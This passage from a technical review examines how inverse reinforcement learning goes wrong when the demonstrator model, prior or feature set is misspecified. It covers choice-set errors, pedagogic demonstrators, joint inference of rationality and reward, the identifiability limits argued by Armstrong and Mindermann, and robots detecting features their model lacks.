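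A learning demonstrator can reveal reward differences that a stationary Boltzmann demonstrator cannot. In another experiment, Giles and Chan used four rewards that differed only by potential shaping. The posterior from stationary demonstrations stayed at the prior, as the theory requires, but with a learning demonstrator and β = 5 it converged on the true reward within 500 trajectories. A learner reacts to each reward as it arrives, so changes in its behaviour show where the rewards are. The observer had to know the demonstrator's learning rule and starting estimates, and the result comes from 10 runs of one small task. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) imitates the agent's policies as it learns and estimates the reward from those imitations, and it worked on simple motion-planning problems.

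### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) calls this an error in the choice set, the list of options the shopper was choosing from.

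This study tested five kinds of error in four 20 × 20 grids containing lava, with 24 trials of each kind. The robot knew the value of reaching the goal and had to infer how the person felt about lava and time spent on the way. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Unlike the studies above, this one measured the posterior's width directly, by comparing its entropy, a measure of spread, with that of the posterior from the correct choice set. Regret here is the return lost compared with a robot that knew the correct choice set, so it can be negative.

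| Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Width of the posterior | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | Usually too narrow | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some extra options added | Usually too wide | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | Usually too narrow | 0.00 |
| No | Some extra options added | Usually too wide | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some added | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

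Mean regret was close to zero whenever the person could choose the best option. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the two choice sets turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and every error is as likely as its swapped version. If a designer habitually forgets options, the regrets would not cancel this way. The posterior's width is wrong in both rows, though the errors in the width average out.

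The severe errors are in the last row. In one example, every route open to the person was poor, and they chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options left out the worse route and included shorter ones with less lava, so the person appeared to have picked the worst option available. The robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. Such cases were rare. The median regret was zero, but the highest was 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

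Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because leaving out real options makes a complete reversal more likely. This works less well when the person noticed only one option. The robot in the peanut example had a complete list of what was on the shelf and still drew the opposite conclusion, and every repeat purchase would make it more confident in it.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, even though they could have avoided the lava by staying away from the goal. The resulting posterior was wrong and wide, with a regret of 0.67. But the robot saw only one demonstration. The person would have given the same demonstration every time, and a robot that counted each repetition as new evidence would have become steadily surer of whichever reward best explained it.

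### Limited attention and incomplete records

A person can also know about something and fail to take it into account. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan using only the objects they attend to. One driver tended to ignore ice, which could make the car slide into cones or parked cars. The researchers generated 100 trajectories from this driver and fitted a standard IRL model to them. They fixed the rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles at their true values, and fitted the rest of the behavior with random choices, a different discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice.

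The fitted model still predicted the wrong behaviour. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This misfit could alert an analyst to the problem, unlike the errors in the commuter example. Banerjee and colleagues used maximum likelihood, so their result does not show how narrow a posterior would have been.

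People's attention can vary from one choice to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the pseudo-true reward for a learner that fits the usual Boltzmann model to comparisons between pairs of options. Uneven attention can add cycles to the data, where A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, and no single reward function can reproduce them. Choosing better questions helps only if it also changes how much attention people give. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tries to direct the person's attention by asking for new demonstrations that focus on neglected features, and then gives each feature its own β.

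The observer may have less information than the demonstrator. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, B looks like the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes. An observer who assumes β = 1 will conclude that B's reward is 1.1 higher for every patient, with a 90% interval from 0.98 to 1.22 after 1,000 patients. This posterior is narrow but wrong, even though it predicts the recorded split between treatments perfectly.

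Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing by looking for the smallest change to the reward in each trajectory that would make the expert's actions look optimal. They tested this on 500 simulated trajectories in each of three navigation tasks. Ordinary IRL matched 59% to 68% of the expert's actions where the hidden information mattered and nearly 100% elsewhere. The adjusted rewards matched at least 97%, and the adjustments were about twice as large when the expert knew two hidden facts instead of one.

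The method also raised the match on real intensive-care records from 63% to 89%. However, it assumes the clinicians were close to optimal, so it would attribute a mistake to missing information. Nobody knows the true reward in those records, so the better match cannot show whether the clinicians made mistakes or information was missing. The method returns a single estimate, so it does not test the width of a posterior.

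Forgetting creates a similar gap between what the person has seen and what they act on. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who had to remember an object while walking through a maze. The observer was given the reward and the form of the memory loss, but not its rate. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the posterior at first hovered between 0.4 and 0.6, because both rates can lead to the same actions, and then settled on 0.4. The posterior's width reflected real ambiguity, as it should when the model is correct.

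### Demonstrators who are trying to teach

People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who just pursues the reward, from a teaching person, who chooses actions that reveal it. In the paper's example, a robot is trying to learn whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement the other half, while a teaching person always walks on the grass. If it is not allowed, both walk on the pavement.

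Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one in three if the robot assumes a literal person, and to zero if it assumes a teacher. If the person is literal, the teaching assumption makes the posterior too narrow, and wrong whenever grass is allowed. The literal assumption makes the posterior too wide when the person is a teacher.

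Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is never the less costly of the two, whether the payoff is the accuracy of the inference or the reward the robot earns:

teacher, robot expecting a teacher ≥ teacher, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, robot expecting a teacher

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it expects. The middle one holds because the teacher is assumed to do at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would.

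They then tested the ranking on demonstrations from 60 online participants in a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible rewards. In half of the task descriptions, the only goal was to score points. The others added a bonus based on how well a learner did after watching. With simulated teachers, the robot that interpreted demonstrations as teaching identified the reward more often than the literal robot, as the theorem implies. With people who had been offered the bonus, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

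Part of the explanation is that people varied. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot expecting teachers fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot expecting teachers was still more accurate than the literal robot, so real people must have also departed from the model in ways the simulation didn't include.

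A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer rewards worse. In the example, three observations come from people with one reward and six from people with another, but the prior treats the two rewards as equally common. The better predictor matches the observed behaviour exactly and gives the nine true rewards a joint probability of 0.125. The worse predictor gives them 0.148, because its error happens to offset the error in the prior. If the prior had matched the actual proportions of one-third and two-thirds, the better predictor would also have given them 0.148.

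## Inferring the demonstrator's rationality together with the reward

A learner that fixes β at the wrong value can become very sure of a wrong reward. It can instead infer β and the reward together from the demonstrations. Joint inference accounts for a person who makes more random mistakes than expected, but not for one who makes the same mistake every time.

### The joint posterior

The learner now needs a prior for β as well as one for the reward. If the two priors are independent, the joint posterior is

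P(R, β | D) ∝ P(R) × P(β) × ∏ [ exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; R)) ]

The product is the same Boltzmann likelihood as before, except that β varies along with R. When a new demonstration ξ arrives, the learner multiplies the probability of each pair (R, β) by the probability of ξ under that pair, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P_new(R, β) = P(ξ | R, β) × P_old(R, β) / Σ P(ξ | R′, β′) × P_old(R′, β′)

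Summing the joint probabilities over β gives the reward posterior. A reward keeps a high probability if it explains the behaviour well at some plausible level of reliability.

### Behaviour depends only on the product βθ

Most of the methods below use a linear reward, R = θ · φ, where φ is a list of features, such as path length, and θ holds their weights. Scaling all the weights scales the Q-values by the same factor, and β only multiplies the Q-values, so demonstrations can determine the product βθ but not β or θ separately.

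In the A-or-B example, a person with θ = 1 and β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time. Suppose the learner considers β = 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely and has a flat prior for θ between −10 and 10. With unlimited data, the learner finds that βθ = 0.5, so θ could be 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The posterior still gives β = 0.5, 1 and 2 different probabilities, about 57%, 29% and 14% respectively.

These percentages come from the prior, as a change of variables shows. Write u = βθ. For a given β, θ equals u/β, and a small range du of u corresponds to a range du/β of θ. In terms of u and β, the joint posterior is

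P(u, β | D) ∝ P(D | u) × P_θ(u/β) × P_β(β) / β

where P_θ and P_β are the two priors. The data appear only in the first factor, which doesn't contain β on its own. Once the data have settled u, the probability of each β is proportional to the remaining factors. With a flat prior on θ and equal weights on β, only 1/β is left, so the three values get weights of 2, 1 and 0.5.

The probability of β = 0.5 starts at 33% and rises to 57% as choices accumulate, which could easily pass for evidence that the person is unreliable. But it would also rise to 57% for someone who picked A 95% of the time. The flat prior spreads u between −5 and 5 if β is 0.5 and between −20 and 20 if β is 2, so any particular value near zero is four times as probable in the first case. Other priors on θ give other answers from the same behaviour:

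| β | Implied θ | Flat prior on θ | Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | Normal prior, standard deviation 0.25 | Flat prior on log θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 47% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 14% | 19% | 69% | 33% |

The effect grows with the number of features, because with k independent weights the factor 1/β becomes 1/β^k. A learner with five weights and a wide flat prior on each would become 97% sure that β = 0.5 without any evidence about β.

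Treating β as unknown still helps in the A-or-B example. After 1,000 choices, the 95% interval for θ is typically 0.22 to 1.22, compared with 0.37 to 0.63 when the learner assumes β = 1. Over repeated trials, the wider interval contains the true value of 1 about 96% of the time. Coverage would be close to 100% for a person with θ = 0.5 and β = 1, and about 83% for someone with θ = 0.25 and β = 2, although all three people behave identically. Average coverage is 95% if the three kinds of people are as common as the learner's posterior implies.

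### What fixes the scale

A known reward or penalty can let the learner estimate β and θ separately. In the earlier coin-toss version of the example, where choosing A sometimes carries a known penalty of 2, the penalty lowers the log odds of choosing A from 0.5 to −0.5. Since a penalty of 2 moves the log odds by 1, β is 0.5 and θ is 1. After 1,000 such choices, the 95% interval for θ typically runs from 0.74 to 1.26, as narrow as if the learner had known β from the start. This works only if the penalty doesn't change how carefully the person chooses.

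Many methods fix the scale by convention instead, for example by requiring the weights in θ to sum to one. The data can then determine β, but β no longer measures rationality alone. A careful person who hardly cares about any of the features gets the same low β as a careless person who cares a lot, and β can also be low because the features leave out something the person wants. As with the bicycle in the commuter example, the lost scale matters mainly when the machine compares the inferred reward with something measured in other units.

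### Simulated and real drivers of a robot

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) tested joint inference on people steering a robot across a floor plan. The plan marks preferred roads, slow areas and places to avoid, and the unknown weights measure how much the person cares about each. The demonstrator model was maximum causal entropy. The paper uses β for temperature, so the values here are converted to this report's convention.

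The experiments covered 300 simulated cases in five environments, with 20 demonstrations in each. The learner chose among 5 to 20 weight vectors of fixed total size and six values of β between 0.1 and 100. Fixing β at a value from the wrong group, for example by treating a novice as an expert, led to about 100 times as much regret as inferring β jointly with the reward.

The learner usually found the right broad level of expertise within five demonstrations, but needed about 15 to estimate the weights well. It could not tell β = 0.1 from β = 0.2 after 20 demonstrations, because simulated people with either value behave almost at random. When the true weights and β were missing from the candidate list, regret was about six times as large as when the list included them.

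A second method searched over continuous values, and after 40 demonstrations its regret was about 40% of the list-based method's. But it no longer fixed the total size of the weights. In the paper's formula the whole reward scales with the weights, so the data again determine only the product of the temperature and the size of the weights, and a normal prior on the temperature had to help separate the two.

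The researchers also applied the list-based method to six real people. Each had drawn the rules for a simulated warehouse and then driven a robot through it once. The learner estimated β at about 3.3 for three of them and near 1 for the other three. The three with the higher estimates broke their own rules less often on average.

For one driver, the joint posterior had two peaks. Either the driver was skilled and didn't care about using the roads, or was unskilled and didn't care about avoiding the restricted areas. The reported averages imply probabilities of roughly 18% and 82%, respectively, if these two explanations account for nearly all of the posterior. The posterior mean matches neither explanation, so a robot that kept only the mean would lose the most useful part of the result, which is that there are two competing explanations.

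Another driver's result looks overconfident. The estimated weight on avoiding restricted areas was zero, although the driver had marked those areas as forbidden and never entered them. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the study cannot measure coverage. Its simulations measured the error of the posterior mean and did not check interval coverage either.

### Asking people to pursue a known reward

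Ghosal and colleagues fixed the scale by telling people what to want. In a calibration phase, the learner gives the person a reward function r′, collects feedback c, and estimates

β̂ = argmax over β of Σ log P(c | r′, β)

where the sum runs over the pieces of feedback. It then holds β at this value while it infers an unknown reward. They estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, since the same person may find one kind of feedback much easier to give than another.

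Simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid with four colours of tile, and the learner chose among 1,000 reward functions of equal length. It saw 20 pieces of calibration feedback and then five pieces about the unknown reward. When the people were noisy, regret was much lower with a fitted β than with the default of 1, and nearly as low as with the true β. When they were more reliable than β = 1 implies, using the default raised regret only a little but made the inferred reward values less accurate. The advice to err towards a low β therefore suits a learner that only needs a good policy better than one that needs accurate reward values.

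They then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people discounted the future too heavily or focused too much on the most intense reward on a route. With both biases together, the default β lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, the fitted β lost 11%, and a perfect model of the biases lost 5%. Fitting β did not clearly help when people were too optimistic about where their actions would lead.

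A close fit to the demonstrator's behaviour did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model matched the biased behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward. Under strong optimism, no candidate gave a good fit. Calibration cannot recover the reward in either case, because the biased behaviour hardly distinguishes one candidate from another under the Boltzmann model.

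Seven people then tried the task with an awkward interface, in which the marker kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. Each person pursued five assigned rewards. The learner estimated β from four of them and was tested on the fifth. Fitting β lowered regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). There was no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from seven people, so the p-values are too small if the test treated the trials as independent.

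Calibration avoids the βθ problem because the learner is given θ when it estimates β. This method assumes that people pursue an assigned score as reliably as they pursue their own goals. The user study could not test this assumption because the rewards held out for testing were also assigned.

### Several demonstrators with different skills

If several people share a reward, a learner can infer how rational they are relative to each other. Suppose one person picks A 62% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time. Their values of βθ are 0.5 and 1, so the second person's β is twice the first's, whatever θ is. The learner still doesn't know the scale of the reward, but it can weigh the two people's choices correctly against each other.

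Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, also allow each person to be mistaken about the reward. Demonstrator i acts on θ + ε_i instead of the true weights θ:

π_i(a | s) ∝ exp( β_i Q(s, a; θ + ε_i) )

The data now determine only β_i(θ + ε_i) for each person. The two people in the example could be equally reliable but disagree about how good A is. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that maximise the likelihood. A fit could even set the shared reward to zero and attribute everyone's behaviour to their individual errors.

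To discourage this, the practical version of their method adds a penalty on the squared size of the errors, which acts as a prior. The penalty is smallest when the shared reward equals the average of the demonstrators' beliefs about it. Individual errors can then cancel out, but an error that all the demonstrators share becomes part of the inferred reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators whose errors were centred on zero in a gridworld, and tested 121 combinations of noise and error. Their method's policies performed 30% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. In Lunar Lander, with three noisy and mistaken demonstrators, their method scored 28% more than the best demonstrator, while a version that ignored differences in skill scored 32% less.

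They also combined simulated expert play with recordings of human players in two Atari games. The method scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, while the version that ignored skill scored 755 and 8,182. These results show that the method can filter out poor data. They provide little evidence about reward uncertainty, since the method returns a single estimate and the paper examines the recovered reward only in the gridworld.

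### False beliefs, temptation and foresight

A model with a single β treats every departure from the best action as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used a joint posterior that also includes what the person believes and how they discount the future. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a nearby treat can temporarily outweigh a better meal farther away. A "naive" person in their model doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" person does and may take a detour to avoid the temptation.

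In one example, someone eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which they reach by a detour that avoids the doughnut shop. A model that allows only random errors infers that they prefer doughnuts. A model that also includes temptation gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because temptation explains the doughnuts and the detour suggests an effort to resist it. This probability is higher if the prior treats large random errors as unlikely.

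When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the person making them preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The model was therefore about as uncertain as human judges. This agreement makes the model more plausible but doesn't show that it is calibrated, because the person was imaginary and had no true preference to recover.

A more flexible model also allows more explanations of the same behavior. If a noodle shop on the detour is closed, the person may have gone that way because they thought it was open. In a second experiment, both the model and human judges rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more plausible than temptation. Temptation was less plausible under the model because it requires a narrow range of values. The café must be better than the doughnuts, but not by so much that the person could easily resist them.

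Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward together with the person's own model of how the world works. This creates another trade-off. Suppose someone's choices show that a fishing trip is worth 1 to them, and a trip without a catch is worth nothing. They might value a catch at 2 and believe the chance is 50%, or value it at 1.25 and believe the chance is 80%. To limit this ambiguity, Wei and colleagues use the prior

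P(reward, beliefs) ∝ exp( λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a) )

where P̂ is the probability the person is assumed to give to each transition that actually occurred. A larger λ ties the person's beliefs more closely to reality.

The prior can make the learner confident in the wrong reward when the demonstrator is an optimist. If the records contain 100 trips, half of them successful, then λ = 1 gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.5 for the value of a catch, but the true value for a person who believes in an 80% chance is 1.25. Because the sum includes every recorded trip, longer records would narrow the interval around 2. Wei and colleagues compute only the most probable combination of reward and beliefs, though they note that approximating the full posterior is feasible. Their main interest is learning policies that perform well outside the recorded data.

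People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, train several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate network sets each policy's weight in each state. They tested this method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of held-out actions for the pedestrians and 72% for the drivers, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

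Better prediction is weak evidence of a better reward here. A network that copied people's actions, without any reward, predicted even better, at 69% and 79%. The rewards from the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. On the highway task, the estimated change in foresight near another vehicle also varied a lot between training runs, so the data may not determine it well. The study reports single estimates of the reward and does not test them against a known true reward.

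### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Each of these models lists in advance the ways a person can go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner could do without such a list. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner already knows the person's policy π in every situation, so observing more environments cannot help.

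Behaviour alone then cannot rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π is compatible with all of them. An earlier theorem on corrupted rewards also implies that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward that fits the behaviour would give that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

A natural response is Occam's razor, a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument runs as follows:

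1. Applying a planner to its reward produces π, and this takes only a short extra program. No explanation of π can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. Some absurd explanations require hardly anything beyond π. The person may want nothing and follow π mechanically. They may want to do exactly what π does at each moment, and do it perfectly. Or they may hate doing what π does, and always choose the action they like least.
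3. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. Take the correct explanation and reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what they really want and fails at it systematically. The behaviour is the same, and the description is about as long.

The proofs assume a programming language that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" in a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases must specify exactly how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

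The fourth step is the most damaging for a reward posterior, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture. In the A-or-B example, a person with θ = −1 and β = −0.5 behaves exactly like one with θ = 1 and β = 0.5. A learner that gave the two equal prior probability would never find out whether the person prefers A. Ordinary joint inference avoids this only because it assumes that β is positive.

The argument shows only that the two descriptions differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, so a simplicity prior could still favour one of them. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The choice of programming language could determine which description is favoured, but no observed behaviour could change the odds.

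Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone, since each absurd explanation has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the second step but allow mixtures of them.

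Their own reply is that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. The assumptions can be modest, such as requiring β to be positive or supposing that people given a score will try to maximise it.

In 2019 Shah and co-authors tried to learn people's biases with a flexible planner instead of specifying them, but they also needed assumptions of this kind. Their planner either started close to noisy rationality or learned from tasks with known rewards.

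Information about how someone decides could also help identify their goal. In a poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, so her action doesn't reveal which goal she has. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell, but only by assuming what each part of it represents.

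### Random mistakes, mixed skill and consistent bias

Joint inference protects a learner against the kinds of demonstrator error that its model includes. Random mistakes are the easiest case, because a learner that knows the penalty can then recover both β and θ from suitable data.

When a demonstrator's skill varies, the learner needs more than one β. In the earlier example, a person judged A when rested and B when tired, and a learner with a single fixed β ranked the two in the wrong order. If the learner instead gives each condition its own β, equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, and puts wide flat priors on both rewards, it assigns a probability of about 82% to A being better, even with plenty of data. This still favors the wrong option, but the remaining uncertainty is a reason to gather more information. If the person also compares A with the baseline when tired, the learner can observe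 that, in the same condition, they choose B over the baseline more often than they choose A over it. The learner can then infer the correct order without relying on the prior.

Allowing for several values of β does not correct for a consistent bias. In the earlier example of the short-sighted person who never notices the far reward, the observer who assumed β = 1 became 91% sure after 100 trips that the near reward was worth 4 and the far one 0. If the observer instead starts by treating β = 0.5, 1 and 2 as equally likely, that probability falls to 35%. The observer is then less sure how much better the near reward is, but still practically certain that it is better, and 94% sure that β is 2, the highest value allowed.

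We can add a fourth candidate with the same prior probability, a person who never sees the far reward and so always goes to the near one. After the same 100 trips, this candidate has a posterior probability of 89%. The posterior probability that the far reward is better is 35%, close to the prior's 40%, because the behaviour of someone who never sees the far reward is no evidence about its value.

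## Priors and feature sets that leave out the true reward

A learner's prior may exclude the true reward, just as its set of demonstrator models may omit the correct one. The prior may also give the true reward too little probability or assume the wrong dependencies among the reward weights.

### Which mistakes more data can repair

Suppose again that a person prefers A to B by 1 and chooses with β = 1, and that the learner knows β. The learner's prior is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the true preference is four standard deviations from the mean. After 100 choices, the 90% interval typically runs from 0.31 to 0.84 and misses the true value. After 1,000 choices, it typically runs from 0.82 to 1.04 and includes it. The prior has about the same weight as 80 choices, so its influence shrinks as the learner observes more of them.

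Data can also overcome a sparse prior, which assumes that most features don't matter. If the learner starts 99% sure that A and B are equally good and gives a 1% chance to A being better by 1, about 41 choices bring the odds to even, and another 41 bring them to 99 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis that A is better.

If the prior instead sets a hard limit of 0.5 on preference strength and the true preference is stronger, the posterior concentrates just below 0.5, and more choices move it closer to that limit. The limit does no harm if the learner also infers β and needs only the ranking of the options, because a higher β can compensate for the understated preference strength.

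Demonstrations can correct some wrong correlations between reward weights but not others. Suppose a designer believes that people who want a cup kept away from a laptop usually want it kept away from themselves too, and gives the two weights a correlation of 0.9. Demonstrations that determine only the laptop weight then cut the standard deviation of the other weight by 56%. If the correlation is wrong, demonstrations that test both weights will correct it, but the posterior keeps the prior's assumption along directions that no demonstration tests.

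The worst case is a missing feature, since the prior then gives zero probability to every reward that depends on it.

### A cup kept away from the body

A person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to a table. On each of 20 trips there are two possible routes, and the person always takes the one farther from their body. The robot's reward function has no feature for distance from the person's body. The robot's prior gives equal probability to two goals, keeping the cup low over the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The two routes always differ by one unit in height and one unit in distance from the laptop. The robot assumes β = 3, so it predicts that the person will take the better route for their goal 95% of the time.

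The person cares about neither goal. By chance, they choose the lower route on 11 trips and the route farther from the laptop on 9. Each trip that fits one goal but not the other multiplies the odds by e³ in favor of the goal it fits, so the robot reaches odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, that the person wants the cup low. If independent coin tosses decide height and laptop distance on each trip, odds at least this extreme for either goal arise about 64% of the time.

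The favoured goal fits these choices very badly, since the model's prediction was about 19 matches and there were 11. The odds don't reflect this poor fit because they only compare the two goals with each other.

### Treating β as confidence in the candidates

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, argued that a robot should also check whether any of its candidates is right. To do this, they treated β as the robot's confidence that its hypothesis space can explain what the person did, whereas other methods treat it as the person's skill. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method from corrections to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

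The robot keeps a joint posterior over β and the reward weights θ. Every θ has length one, which fixes the scale. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand the input. It can then ask for help, ignore the input or learn less from it.

The 2020 experiments allowed nine values of β, spaced from 0.01 to 100. If the robot in the cup example starts by treating these nine values as equally likely, the probability that the person wants the cup low falls from 99.8% to 56%, and 96% of the posterior is on β values of 0.3 or less. At such low values, the choices hardly change the robot's beliefs from its prior.

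Bobu and colleagues (2020) first illustrated the method on a robot arm, using 19 candidate weight vectors over three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave a posterior concentrated on the right weights and the highest β. A real person's noisier demonstration of the same goal also favoured the right weights, but with a lower β and a wider spread. Distance from the person's body was not one of the features, and a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the body left the posterior spread almost evenly over all 19 candidates at the lowest values of β.

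They then collected demonstrations from 12 people in four situations.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Posterior from one demonstration | Posterior from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right goal and high β for 10 of the 12 | Right goal, with β around 1 |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several goals favoured in the example shown | Right goal, with fairly high β |
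| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal and low β in the example shown | No clear goal, with β even lower |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Laptop goal with high β if the route also avoided the laptop | Low β, with the laptop goal slightly ahead |

In the second row, the robot had the right feature but a poor model of how people would demonstrate it. Lowering the cup to table height immediately and keeping it there earned the best score, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration could therefore wrongly suggest that the feature was missing.

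### Corrections by hand

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. Someone who pushes the arm away from their body may also lower the cup a little, and a robot that knows only about height will conclude that they want it lower. Computing the full joint posterior during a push would be too slow, so Bobu and colleagues (2018) estimated β from how efficient the push was. In the notation of the later paper,

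β̂ = k / [ 2λ ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much effort counts. If the person pushes with a strength of 10, and a push of 9.9 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, the person was probably trying to correct the cup's height. If a push of 4 would have been enough, β̂ is about 42 times smaller, and the person was probably trying to correct something else.

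The robot then updates its weights by

θ_new = θ_old − α p [ Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path) ]

where Φ adds up each feature along a path, α is a step size, and p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. The weights here are costs, which is why the sign is negative. A robot with a fixed β in effect sets p = 1 for every push.

To learn how β̂ relates to p, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body while the robot followed a fixed path. They then computed β̂ as if the robot's model had included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017) and close to zero otherwise. Even pushes meant to correct a missing feature noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have inferred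 false preferences.

Another 12 people corrected the robot while it was learning. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. In these tasks, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed (p = 0.001). Regret was the difference in features between the desired path and the actual one. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated.

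The study gives good evidence that discounting poorly explained pushes prevents harm. It gives less evidence about calibration, because the correction method keeps a single estimate of θ and the study measured regret, not coverage. The robot had also learned what unexplained pushes look like from the same kinds of corrections it later faced, so it might judge unfamiliar kinds less reliably.

### How long detection takes

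A robot moving among people has to notice quickly when its model of them has failed. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time a robot could take to notice. They treated the robot's belief as a system controlled by the person's movements, then searched for the movements that would lead the robot to a chosen belief soonest.

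In their example, a robot in a simulated bookshop assumes that a pedestrian is heading for the door. It considers only two values of β, 1 if that assumption explains the person's movements and 0 if it doesn't, and observes the person about every 0.45 seconds. Starting from even odds, the shortest time in which the robot could become 90% sure that β = 0 ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds (two to six observations) across 1,010 starting positions. Detection was fast in the open space near the door, where the person could walk away from it, and slow in a cramped corner, where every move that avoided a collision was also consistent with heading for the door.

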